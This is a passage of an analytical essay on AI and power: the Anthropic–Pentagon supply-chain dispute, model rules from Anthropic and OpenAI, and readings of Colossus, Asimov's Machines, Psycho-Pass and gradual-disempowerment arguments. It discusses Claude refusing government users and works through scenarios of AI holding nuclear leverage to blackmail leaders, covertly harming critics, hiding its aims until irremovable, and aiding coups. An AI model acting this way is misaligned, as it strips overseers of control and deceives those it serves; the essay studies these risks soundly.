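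Lin concluded that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. A few days before the punishment, Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and months later the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The government said in a court filing that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. This claim is probably the most damaging evidence against the government's position, because if Anthropic's signature would not have reduced the risk, it is hard to see why Hegseth's ultimatum demanded it.

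The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. It also left the second designation in force, and on September 3 Michael announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld that second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused government users more than once. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao held that this could count as manipulation even if Anthropic meant well. They gave little weight to Anthropic's inability to reach installed models, because the Pentagon would soon need new ones, which Anthropic would also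 train. They also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound. In the incident that the government cited repeatedly in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The argument about future models is much stronger, because testing today's Claude reveals little about what Anthropic might put in the next version.

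Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent she argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it should mean something deceptive and hostile. That seems the better reading, although Congress chose broader words in this law than in the other one. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's definition could reach ordinary licence terms. CCIA supported Anthropic in court, but its worry is reasonable, since many software companies forbid some uses of their products and could enforce the ban.

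On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

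### The case against a supplier's veto

Americans can't vote out Amodei as they can a president. Congress and the courts already limit surveillance and war, and a company that adds its own limits is making public policy without a mandate. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that balancing the risks of military AI is a job for the President and the Secretary of War (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). People who like Anthropic's two limits might object if a supplier refused to let the army use its AI to defend an ally because its chief executive disliked the alliance.

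A commander also has to know that a system will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. He objects to a company that supplies a critical system while keeping control over lawful uses of it. Thayer, who works for the America First Policy Institute and filed a brief for the government, has a point, because refusing to sell a tool is much less disruptive than selling it and then arguing about its use in the middle of a war.

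The Pentagon's fear about altered models also resembles the concern about *secret loyalty*. A company that can train a model to refuse a task could train it to serve the company's interests in other ways, and buyers may not be able to tell. This is a serious reason to distrust any AI supplier. It applies equally to those that have accepted all lawful uses, because buyers can't tell from a contract whether a model has a secret loyalty. Outside audits and buying from several independent companies, which Forethought recommends, would address the problem more directly.

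All of this supports the Pentagon's right to stop buying Claude, a right Anthropic never disputed. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply choose not to buy the product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon answered that contractors might build Claude into systems they sell to the military, and the court accepted that checking each use would take too long.

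In the California case, though, the Justice Department said the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. This exception is odd for a government that fears sabotage, because code is an obvious place to hide it.

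### What "all lawful uses" would allow

The best argument for Anthropic's limit on surveillance is that the law has relied on agencies having too few analysts. An agency can lawfully buy location data, photographs and public posts on millions of Americans, but it could never have hired enough people to combine them into a file on each person. An AI system could do this without breaking any rule about collecting the data. Congress might want to forbid the practice, but it would count as "lawful" until Congress did so.

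The executive's own lawyers also usually decide first what is lawful, and they may do so in secret. The phone-records programme ran for nine years before an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise it. A supplier's refusal, by contrast, takes effect at once. If AI takes over the work of officials and of soldiers like Kwak, the company that trains it may be one of the few parties still able to refuse.

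Anthropic is an imperfect replacement for people like Kwak. He knew what he was being asked to do, whereas Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude and would have to trust the Pentagon to honor the contract. The surveillance limit also protects only Americans. It would apparently not have protected a foreign student in Boston whose posts the State Department wanted to search, even though the First Amendment protected that student's speech.

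Congress could settle much of the dispute by writing the two limits into law. Elected representatives would then be setting the limits, as the government's supporters want, and the limits would bind every supplier, not just the most reluctant one.

### What the companies tell their models

AI companies restrict their customers through contracts, but they also publish rules for the models themselves. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to act as one of the "many hands" that can refuse to help with a power grab, and forbids it outright to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Anthropic wants Claude to judge whether people are gaining power by fair means, whether elections, courts and the press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider that laws may fail to prevent abuses of power,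 or may change in ways that make such abuses easier. A model that followed this advice might refuse a lawful order, which the Pentagon says it can't accept.

How far this applies to the military is unclear. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. The Pentagon uses a special version, Claude Gov. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* also finds it very unclear what Claude should do if the people in command are illegitimate. When Claude disagrees with Anthropic, it may refuse to take part but do no more. This limit doesn't apply if Claude has good reason to think that the Wagner Group, a mercenary company, has stolen it. Neither case clearly covers an elected government that forced Anthropic to hand Claude over.

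OpenAI leaves less of this judgement to its models. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI pledges not to let anyone use them for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. But *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that OpenAI doesn't want the models to pursue it on their own. It says they should follow a chain of command, because otherwise OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

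OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026 around five values, which include human agency and harm minimisation. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, within boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. This probably makes OpenAI a more predictable military supplier than a company whose model weighs the legitimacy of its orders. It also means resistance to an abuse of power would have to come mainly from OpenAI's boundaries, and therefore from the people who run OpenAI.

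### Whether the rules would survive pressure

A company can rewrite its AI's rules whenever it likes. An essay on the legal site Lawfare therefore objects to calling such rules a "constitution", because a real one protects the ruled by limiting the ruler's power. thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, replies in effect that it would be foolish to make such an early draft hard to amend. Both are right, but making the document easy to amend also makes it easy for the company to weaken it when the government demands it.

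The government can put strong pressure on a supplier. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its defence-related revenue. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. The export-control order in June was a separate matter, but it showed another way to put pressure on the company. Anthropic has nevertheless kept its two limits since February. This is decent evidence that a rich company with access to independent courts can hold out for some months, but weak evidence of how a smaller company would fare, or any company in a country where judges do what the president wants.

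It remains unsettled whether the government could compel a supplier. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the demand after someone else found a way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to obey.

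The FBI's solution shows the main weakness of any supplier's refusal, which is that the government needs only one company to agree. Suppose four companies could supply a surveillance system, and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all four refused would be about 41% (0.8⁴). If seeing a rival punished cut each company's chance of refusing to 50%, the chance that all four refused would fall to about 6%. Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

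Employees can resist as well. Workers from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Refusing to build a system would give them more influence than signing a brief, but only while the companies still need people to build it.

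## Colossus and rule by a machine that no one can switch off

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), engineers finish and hand over a dangerous computer that they could have refused to build. It will control every nuclear missile of the United States of North America. Its designer, Charles Forbin, tells the President he has doubts, but the President is eager to give up the responsibility. Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) follows much the same plot with a prouder Forbin. In both, the machine ends up ruling the world.

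### How the leaders lose control

In the film, Colossus fills caverns under the Rocky Mountains, with its own nuclear reactor and a radioactive moat. Forbin boasts at a televised briefing that no human being can touch it. The President announces that the machine took over the country's defence at three that morning. He says it makes better decisions than humans because it feels no fear, hate or envy.

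Almost at once, Colossus reports that another system exists. It is Guardian, a similar Soviet computer that American intelligence had missed. Colossus asks for a link to it. In the film, Forbin's staff refuse at first, and Colossus seems to accept this, which reassures them. The President then allows the link, hoping to learn what the Soviet machine can do. The two computers start with multiplication tables and within hours are exchanging mathematics that nobody can follow.

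Both governments now fear for their military secrets, so their leaders agree to cut the link. When the leaders refuse the machines' demand to restore it, Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union and Guardian fires one at Texas. Neither machine will shoot the missiles down until the link is working again. In the novel, the leaders give in and the machines destroy both missiles, but the explosions kill thousands. In the film, Colossus stops the missile heading for Texas, but the Soviets reconnect Guardian too late to save a Siberian oil complex and a nearby town. To cover this up, Washington announces that a test missile veered off course and Moscow blames a meteorite, so the public doesn't learn that the machines have begun giving orders.

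The computers merge. They order Soviet agents to kill Guardian's designer, whom they no longer need, and Colossus puts Forbin under constant watch. His colleague Cleo Markham pretends to be his lover so that they can talk in private. Through her, Forbin helps organise a plan to disarm the missiles during routine maintenance.

Colossus discovers the attempts to sabotage it. In the novel, it explodes a sabotaged warhead in its silo and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. In the film, it orders the execution of programmers who tried to overload it, and later detonates two missiles, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, while addressing the world. It offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead." It also demands a larger computer, on the Isle of Wight in the novel and on Crete in the film, and the island's inhabitants have to leave. When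 it predicts that Forbin will come to love it, he answers "Never!", though the novel ends with a less certain "Never?"

*The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) summarises Jones's two sequels. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), a sect worships the machine, while Markham, now Forbin's wife, helps lead a resistance that disables it with advice from Mars. Her fellow plotter Blake immediately tries to take power, using automated warships. In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians come to take half the Earth's oxygen. Forbin and Blake have to revive Colossus, which agrees gentler terms with the Martians and stays on as humanity's guardian until people can look after themselves.

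### Why anyone would remove the off switch

*Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, an essay on the film's technology, finds most of the plot believable but questions why engineers would make their machine impossible to unplug: "Who thought this was a good idea?" The characters mostly praise the machine's calm and its safety from saboteurs. Nuclear deterrence is a better reason for the design, and many strategists of the time would have recognised it.

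A country deters a nuclear attack by threatening to strike back. Let B be what an enemy would gain by attacking, L what it would lose if the victim retaliated, and q the chance that the victim does retaliate. Attacking pays whenever:

B > q × L

The weak point is q. Once the missiles have landed, retaliation saves nobody, so a president might decide against it, and an enemy who expects this has less to fear. By 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling had made well known the idea that people can make a threat more believable by visibly giving up their ability to back out. A computer that is certain to fire, and that nobody can stop, brings q close to 1.

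The President is also right to announce the machine, since it can't deter an enemy that hasn't heard of it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a rogue American general attacks the Soviet Union before it has told anyone about its automatic doomsday device.

By the same formula, the President gains little from handing the decision to a machine. If the enemy would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as it could gain from an attack, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to cancel the gain. A human president might well retaliate, so the enemy already faces at least that chance. The argument for a machine is stronger for allies, whom Colossus also defends, because an enemy could reasonably doubt that a human president would risk New York to avenge Paris.

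The President has to weigh this gain against the danger of a mistake. In September 1983, Soviet satellites gave a warning that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could not launch anything himself, but he correctly judged the warning to be false and told his superiors so. If an automatic system had a 1% chance each year of firing by mistake, it would have about a 39% chance of doing so within 50 years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

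Real governments found ways to make retaliation likely without removing people entirely from the decision. Missile submarines are hard to find, so a leader can wait out a doubtful warning and still strike back. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Its designers considered making it fully automatic, but the version they built left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

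The strategist Herman Kahn described a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve. If both drivers do this, they crash. In *Colossus*, the United States gives a computer irreversible control of its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union does the same almost immediately. The two computers avoid a war by working together, which neither government had considered.

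### Hostages to their own threat

The commitment that was supposed to frighten an enemy works just as well on the people who made it. When Colossus demands the link back, both leaders are in the position of the enemy in the formula. If giving in costs them C, they should give in whenever:

C < q × L

They have gone to great trouble to bring q close to 1, and L is now a town or a city. Restoring a data link, installing a camera or shooting a scientist is a much smaller loss than that, so the leaders meet every demand, and through these demands the machine governs the world.

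People can resist a human blackmailer partly because the blackmailer also has something to lose. Colossus has no cities to lose, and its designers made it safe from attack. The leaders also can't reduce the threat by bargaining over deadlines, as the destruction of the Siberian town shows.

Colossus still needs many people. *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that Colossus can launch the American missiles but can't aim them. It also has no robots, so technicians have to retarget the warheads, fit the cameras and build the machine a voice, and somebody has to carry out the executions. These people could check Colossus by refusing, as Kwak did in Seoul, but a refusal might cause the deaths of a hundred thousand strangers, so most decent people would probably comply.

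### The cameras come afterwards

In Xinjiang and in *Person of Interest*, surveillance helps someone gain power or helps the state keep its power over a population. Colossus takes power with missiles and only then starts watching individuals closely. It monitors the world's electronic communications from the beginning, through more than 100,000 sensors and other devices, but it does this to detect an attack. After the first launches, the staff install cameras in Forbin's rooms and in the missile silos on the machine's orders.

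Colossus needs those cameras because a conspiracy among the maintenance crews is one of the few threats left to it. The conspirators in the film plan to replace the missiles' triggers with fakes over three years. The United States had 1,054 land-based missiles when the film came out, so the crews would have had to disarm about one a day. If each replacement had a 99.9% chance of escaping notice, the chance of finishing undetected would be only about 35% (0.999¹⁰⁵⁴). Stopping halfway would achieve little, since a handful of working warheads is enough to hold a country hostage.

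The conspirators think they are succeeding because Colossus watches them for some time without reacting. Its cameras swivel and show a red light, so people can see where it is looking. This makes them less oppressive than Orwell's telescreens, which might be on at any moment, but may also have given the conspirators false confidence. Colossus waits until the whole world is listening before it punishes them. Like Samaritan, which tested the official who was supposed to control it, Colossus learns more by letting people plot than by stopping them at once.

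Undoing the takeover would become harder still if people stopped wanting to. Colossus expects them to defend it out of "the most enduring trait in man: self-interest". *Evil AI @ The Movies* doubts that many people will love the machine, but finds some logic in the prediction, since a generation that had grown up without war might hesitate to risk a rebellion. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* expects the machine to stay in charge, and takes the film's moral to be that people are better off free and foolish, even at the risk of nuclear war. Colossus's brutality in the film makes this moral easy to accept.

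The Cold War ended without a Colossus, and *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* credits diplomacy, public education, fear and Petrov. That outcome is a good reason to doubt that the world needed a machine dictator, but it is weaker evidence that people were managing the danger well, because a single false alarm could have led to nuclear war.

### A machine's takeover and a person's

The story is about an AI takeover, since no human commands Colossus once it has fired a missile against its makers' wishes. But a person could have done nearly everything Colossus does. If a general had secretly arranged for Colossus to obey him before the engineers sealed the mountain, he could have fired one missile to prove he was serious, demanded cameras in the silos, and had the programmers shot.

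Tom Davidson made a similar argument when he announced Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups. He described the threat of people seizing power with AI as closely analogous to that of AI seizing power itself, and wrote that most of the report's routes to a coup would also work for an AI acting on its own behalf. An AI's hidden loyalty, for example, could serve the AI itself as easily as a chief executive. He concluded that many of the report's precautions, such as audits for hidden aims, protect against both threats.

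*Colossus* supports his point about the most important precaution in the story. If the computer had needed officers to launch the missiles, they could have stopped both the machine and the imaginary general. The two threats differ more in how anyone could detect them. A general has to give instructions to somebody or something, and an auditor might find those instructions. Nobody gives Colossus a secret instruction, and Forbin is as surprised as everyone else. An inspector who examined Colossus on the first morning would have had to predict a conclusion that the machine may not have reached yet.

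An off switch also affects the two threats differently. It protects a country against a disobedient machine, but whoever holds it can disarm the country. A plotter would want sole control of it. Forbin's government could have required several people in different branches to use the switch together, which would have made a coup harder. This would also have made retaliation slightly less certain, but the formula suggests that the country could have tolerated that.

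Some people who discussed Davidson's announcement wondered whether a human takeover might be less bad than an AI takeover. If a human takeover destroyed a tenth of the value of the future and an AI takeover destroyed nearly all of it, a dictator who ended the race to build ever stronger AI might be worth having if the risk of AI takeover was above 10%. Davidson would probably reject that assumption, since he has argued that rule by one person might be even worse than an AI takeover.

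Another participant replied that anyone who uses AI to seize power probably also makes it very easy for the AI to seize power for itself. The plotter has to trust the AI with the job, and can't easily employ people to keep an eye on it, because most people oppose the plan. This matters a great deal to the calculation. Let r be the risk of an AI takeover if nobody attempts a coup, and s the chance that the plotter's AI keeps the power it seizes. The expected losses, as shares of the future's value, are:

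without the coup: r

with the coup: s + 0.1 × (1 − s)

If r is 20%, the coup is the better choice only when s is below about 11%. So the coup would have to cut the risk of an AI takeover almost in half, but the reply gives good reasons to expect it to raise that risk. The same participant added that if the AI did hand power back to the plotter, this would suggest that it had been obedient all along, and that there had been little risk of an AI takeover to prevent.

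The reply is convincing about plotters who rely on AI for force or strategy. Tegmark's Omegas take Prometheus's advice on whom to bribe, and in *Person of Interest* Greer hands Samaritan his power. The President in *Colossus* removes the same human checks to impress an enemy, with the same result, though he isn't plotting. The reply applies less well to ordinary backsliding, in which a leader keeps thousands of human supporters who might notice if the AI stopped obeying. It hardly applies to a police force that uses facial recognition, because that software can't plot.

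It can also be hard to tell which kind of takeover has happened. The discussion included the case of an AI that keeps a human leader in place for a while because this helps it deal with other countries. Colossus similarly uses Forbin as its spokesman and leaves both governments in office to pass on its orders. The best test is what happens when the leader gives an order that the machine opposes. The leaders in *Colossus* learn that they are no longer in command soon after they cut the link. A dictator with a more patient AI might go for years without giving an order it opposed, and would feel in command the whole time.

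### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out what the President does in *Colossus*, which is to hand that decision to a computer. But the affirmation was a political statement that didn't provide for inspections or define control. An officer with three minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is arguably in control, but may have little choice except to trust the computer.

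Both countries will probably keep this promise because, with submarines at sea, neither has much to gain from a machine that launches by itself. Drones and missile defences are a harder case, because they may have to react within seconds, and a side that waits for human approval could lose.

Xi's talks with President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026 went further, if the American account is accurate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him most fully. Bessent said that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for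 superintelligence, and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

Those two statements are different commitments. The first covers every military decision but only requires that humans be "involved", which could mean that somebody reads a report. The second forbids autonomy outright, but only in major actions, which might allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets in a minor one.

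None of this appeared in the written statements released after the talks. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", and Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without describing them. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the talks, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. They had not said what makes an action "major", whether a person must approve each strike or only the whole operation, or what would happen if one side broke its word.

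Checking compliance would be difficult even with a detailed text. Satellites can count missile silos, but whether a drone waits for a person's approval depends on its software, which its owner could change after an inspection. The United States or China could abandon this commitment without the other noticing, unlike Colossus's builders, who could never take theirs back. An unwritten agreement may still be useful, because it gives officers and officials in both countries something to cite when a colleague proposes taking people out of a decision.

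The agreement also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic. Even if the Pentagon objected only to a supplier having a veto, it turned down a chance to put a limit on autonomous weapons in writing.

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be close to a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The proposal is broader than the other two because it isn't limited to weapons, and independent checks would address the main weakness of the Shenzhen agreement. But no other country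 is bound by it yet, and the governments with the most advanced military AI have the most reason to keep inspectors out.

"Human control" is also a poor safeguard against a human takeover. A robot army that obeyed one president would satisfy the Lima statement and Bessent's account of Shenzhen, because a person would be making the decisions. The Manchester Compact could do better if its independent checks covered which people give the orders and who can overrule them.

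## Machines accepted as rulers, from Asimov to Albania

Colossus promises peace and kills people who resist. The American writer Isaac Asimov had a much higher opinion of machines and imagined computers that govern without threatening anyone. Few people in these stories resist the computers, because life under them is good.

### The Machines' small mistakes

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) takes place in 2052. The world has four Regions, and a computer called a Machine plans the economy of each. War and unemployment have disappeared. Then Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, hears of faults that should be impossible. The steel industry has made 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, Spanish mercury mines are producing too little, and a hydroponics plant in China is laying people off.

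Nobody can open a Machine and find the fault, because no human can follow its design. Engineers used a robot brain to help them calculate a better one, and repeated the process through ten steps. They trust the Machines because of the First Law of Robotics, which forbids every robot in Asimov's stories to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. When Byerley asks about the errors, a Machine replies only that the matter admits of no explanation.

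Byerley notices that several of the faults involve members of the Society for Humanity, a small movement of influential people who oppose the Machines. He suspects them of disobeying instructions so that the Machines look bad, and he wants to ban the Society. But first he consults Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds.

Calvin tells him the ban would be pointless. Whenever an executive disobeys, the Machine learns how far that person tends to stray and allows for it in the next instruction. Disobedience therefore can't cause lasting errors, so the Machines must have made these on purpose. The errors hurt their opponents, who lost a factory or a good position but were not ruined. Calvin concludes that the Machines have extended the First Law from individual human beings to humanity. Humanity would suffer without them, so they have to protect themselves, with as little harm as possible. They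 keep this secret because the truth would hurt people too.

Calvin's argument depends heavily on its first step. Byerley's theory also predicts errors wherever members of the Society work, and she rejects it only because she assumes that the Machines correct perfectly for disobedience, which the errors gave reason to doubt. If she is right, the First Law also protects people much less than it used to, because Machines that were once forbidden to harm anyone, even their critics, can now harm any person whose loss they consider worthwhile for humanity.

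Byerley is appalled that people no longer have any say in their future. Calvin answers that they never did, because economic and social forces they didn't understand had always decided it for them. She adds that war can now always be avoided, and that "only the Machines, from now on, are inevitable." She has a point about most people in history, but voters who have thrown out a bad government did have a say. Byerley is also an odd defender of human rule, because he may be a robot. Calvin suspects this in an earlier story, "Evidence", in which he wins an election without anyone finding out whether he is one.

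Nobody commands the Machines. They need executives to carry out their plans but can work around any who refuse. People would have to organise to end their rule, and the Machines deal with such movements while they are still small.

### One voter for the whole country

In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), only one person takes part in the 2008 United States elections. A giant computer called Multivac picks Norman Muller, a shop clerk from Indiana, as the most representative citizen. It questions him for about three hours on subjects such as the price of eggs, while instruments record his body's reactions. Nobody asks him which candidate he prefers. Multivac works out from his answers who would have won every national, state and local contest. Muller didn't want to be chosen, but afterward he is proud of having exercised his right to vote.

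Asimov was exaggerating something viewers had recently seen on television. On election night in 1952, CBS used the UNIVAC computer to forecast the result from early returns. It predicted a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower so early that the staff didn't believe it and held the forecast back.

A poll of *n* people has a margin of error of roughly 1/√n, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 100 points for one person. Muller's opinions are therefore almost worthless as a poll, so Multivac must already have nearly everything it needs from other data.

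The story is funny partly because the system might work. Elections show a government what people want, and Multivac could easily do that better than ballots. But elections also let people remove a government that wants to stay in power. If Multivac began choosing politicians who would never switch it off, Muller would be just as proud of his part, and there would be no ballots to recount.

### The brains inside the Sibyl System

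The Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass* (2012) is set about a century in the future. Street scanners read people's mental states, and the Sibyl System turns the readings into a "crime coefficient", a measure of how likely each person is to commit a crime. Sibyl also controls police guns. They won't fire at anyone who scores below 100, but they stun people with higher scores and kill those who score 300 or more. Sibyl also identifies which careers will suit people, and most seem content with the result.

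The first episode shows how such a score goes wrong. A man abducts and assaults a woman, and her terror raises her own coefficient until the police are ready to kill her. Akane Tsunemori, an inspector on her first day, stuns a colleague to stop him from firing and calms the woman until her score falls. Sibyl also makes the opposite mistake. Shogo Makishima can murder people without becoming agitated, so his score stays low and the guns don't fire at him.

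The public believes that Sibyl is an impartial computer. Tsunemori discovers that it consists of more than 200 human brains, taken from people whose criminal tendencies the scanners can't detect. Some of them were murderers, and Sibyl invites Makishima to join. A small, secret group of people therefore rules Japan through what everyone else takes for a machine. Tsunemori keeps the secret because she fears that society would collapse, but she tells Sibyl that someone will switch it off one day.

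### Agreeing to a ruler nobody can check

The case for rule by machine is strong if the machine is what it appears to be. Human rulers have started wars out of pride, let food rot while people starved, and given public money to their relatives. A machine has no relatives to favor and no desire for luxury. Asimov published "The Evitable Conflict" five years after Hiroshima, in the month the Korean War began, when it was reasonable to think that humanity might not survive many more years of governing itself. Stanisław Lem, who invented King Murdas, praised the story's central idea.

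People also accept many things they can't check for themselves. Few airline passengers could inspect an engine, but engineers and accident investigators can, and passengers can stop flying if too many planes crash. Nobody can inspect the Machines, and anyone who tries to give them up loses influence.

A long record of good government would help less than one might expect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a machine has hidden aims and will behave well until nobody can remove it. An honest machine would also behave well. After ten good years, the chance that it has hidden aims is:

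(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10%

The ten years have ruled out a clumsy machine, but the machine could still be biding its time. People would have better grounds for consent if outsiders could examine the machine's reasoning, or if people could try its rule for a fixed period and reliably end the trial. None of the three stories has either condition. In two of them, the rulers also deceive people about what they are agreeing to, so the consent isn't worth much even to someone who likes the results.

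### Why states have needed their people

The Machines hold on to power deliberately, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI intending it. In their account, economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The other reason, which is easy to overlook because it has always held, is that none of these systems could run without people. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

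Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. The historian Charles Tilly saw this need as a major reason states became more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers has to build schools, and one that wants a motivated army may have to offer soldiers political rights. Kulveit and colleagues add that investing in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from dictatorships into democracies after about two generations.

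This incentive works even on a selfish ruler. Suppose educating a child costs the state K and raises that person's lifetime output by G, of which the state takes a share t in tax. The education pays for itself whenever:

t × G > K

If the tax rate is 30%, an education that costs $100,000 and adds $400,000 to output brings in $120,000 in tax. If AI does most of the skilled work and the same education adds only $200,000, it brings in $60,000, which is less than it cost, so the ruler would need some other reason to care about the child.

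Oil money weakens this incentive, as Forethought also warned, and can buy a government the loyalty of the army and the elite. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil, which is encouraging for countries that are already democracies when AI arrives. Still, Norway needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, ministries and army, so its example is only a partial test of the argument.

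### How the losses feed one another

A company that replaces workers with AI saves money, so its competitors have to follow. The workers lose their wages, so they matter less as customers, and they can no longer threaten to strike. The company can spend some of its profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and win rules that help it automate further. Employers and students stop investing in skills that a machine may soon have, so fewer people can manage without the machine.

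Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Some rulers also want AI officials because they distrust human ones. Politicians might still win elections and hold office, but rely on AI to determine which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

Culture could change as people turn to AI for news, advice and company. Ideas that badly damage the communities that hold them have tended to die out, because they needed living believers. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI systems could keep such ideas alive without human believers.

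Attempts to repair one loss may cause another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody has to go hungry. But citizens lose the influence they had when they funded the government, and it gains power over them because they depend on it for money. A government that protects people from manipulative AI could similarly end up deciding what they are allowed to hear.

In the milder outcome, which is close to life under Asimov's Machines, people are rich and safe but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues allow that this might bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even as the economy booms. Neither outcome requires a small group to end up in charge, since gradual disempowerment can take power from presidents and billionaires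 too.

### Wouldn't people stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have trouble stopping this even if they notice it, because a company or country that refuses to automate will lose ground to those that do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the argument too mechanical. In Jedlička's reading, every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People have historically fought over new technologies and changed how they developed. They also act on what they expect, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of AI could cause mass movements and serious conflict before AI can replace most workers. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

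This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as the default future. That is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, because they do discuss resistance and suggest remedies, but they say much more about why resistance would fail than about how it might succeed. A lot depends on timing. If Jedlička is right that fear comes early, people may act while employers still need them and a strike is still a threat.

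People could also live on shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of them stayed rich for generations, which makes the comparison less frightening, but most people today own far less than an aristocrat did.

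Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if every AI did what its user wanted, because competition limits what users can ask for, and society as a whole can drift as a result. This seems right about firms that have to cut costs, but it underestimates how much good advice might help, since an honest AI could warn its users about the drift and help them agree on limits. Kulveit and colleagues suggest something similar, AI delegates that would argue for people's interests at machine speed. They also propose taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but regard such rules mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to evade it. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

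### What people say about AI politicians

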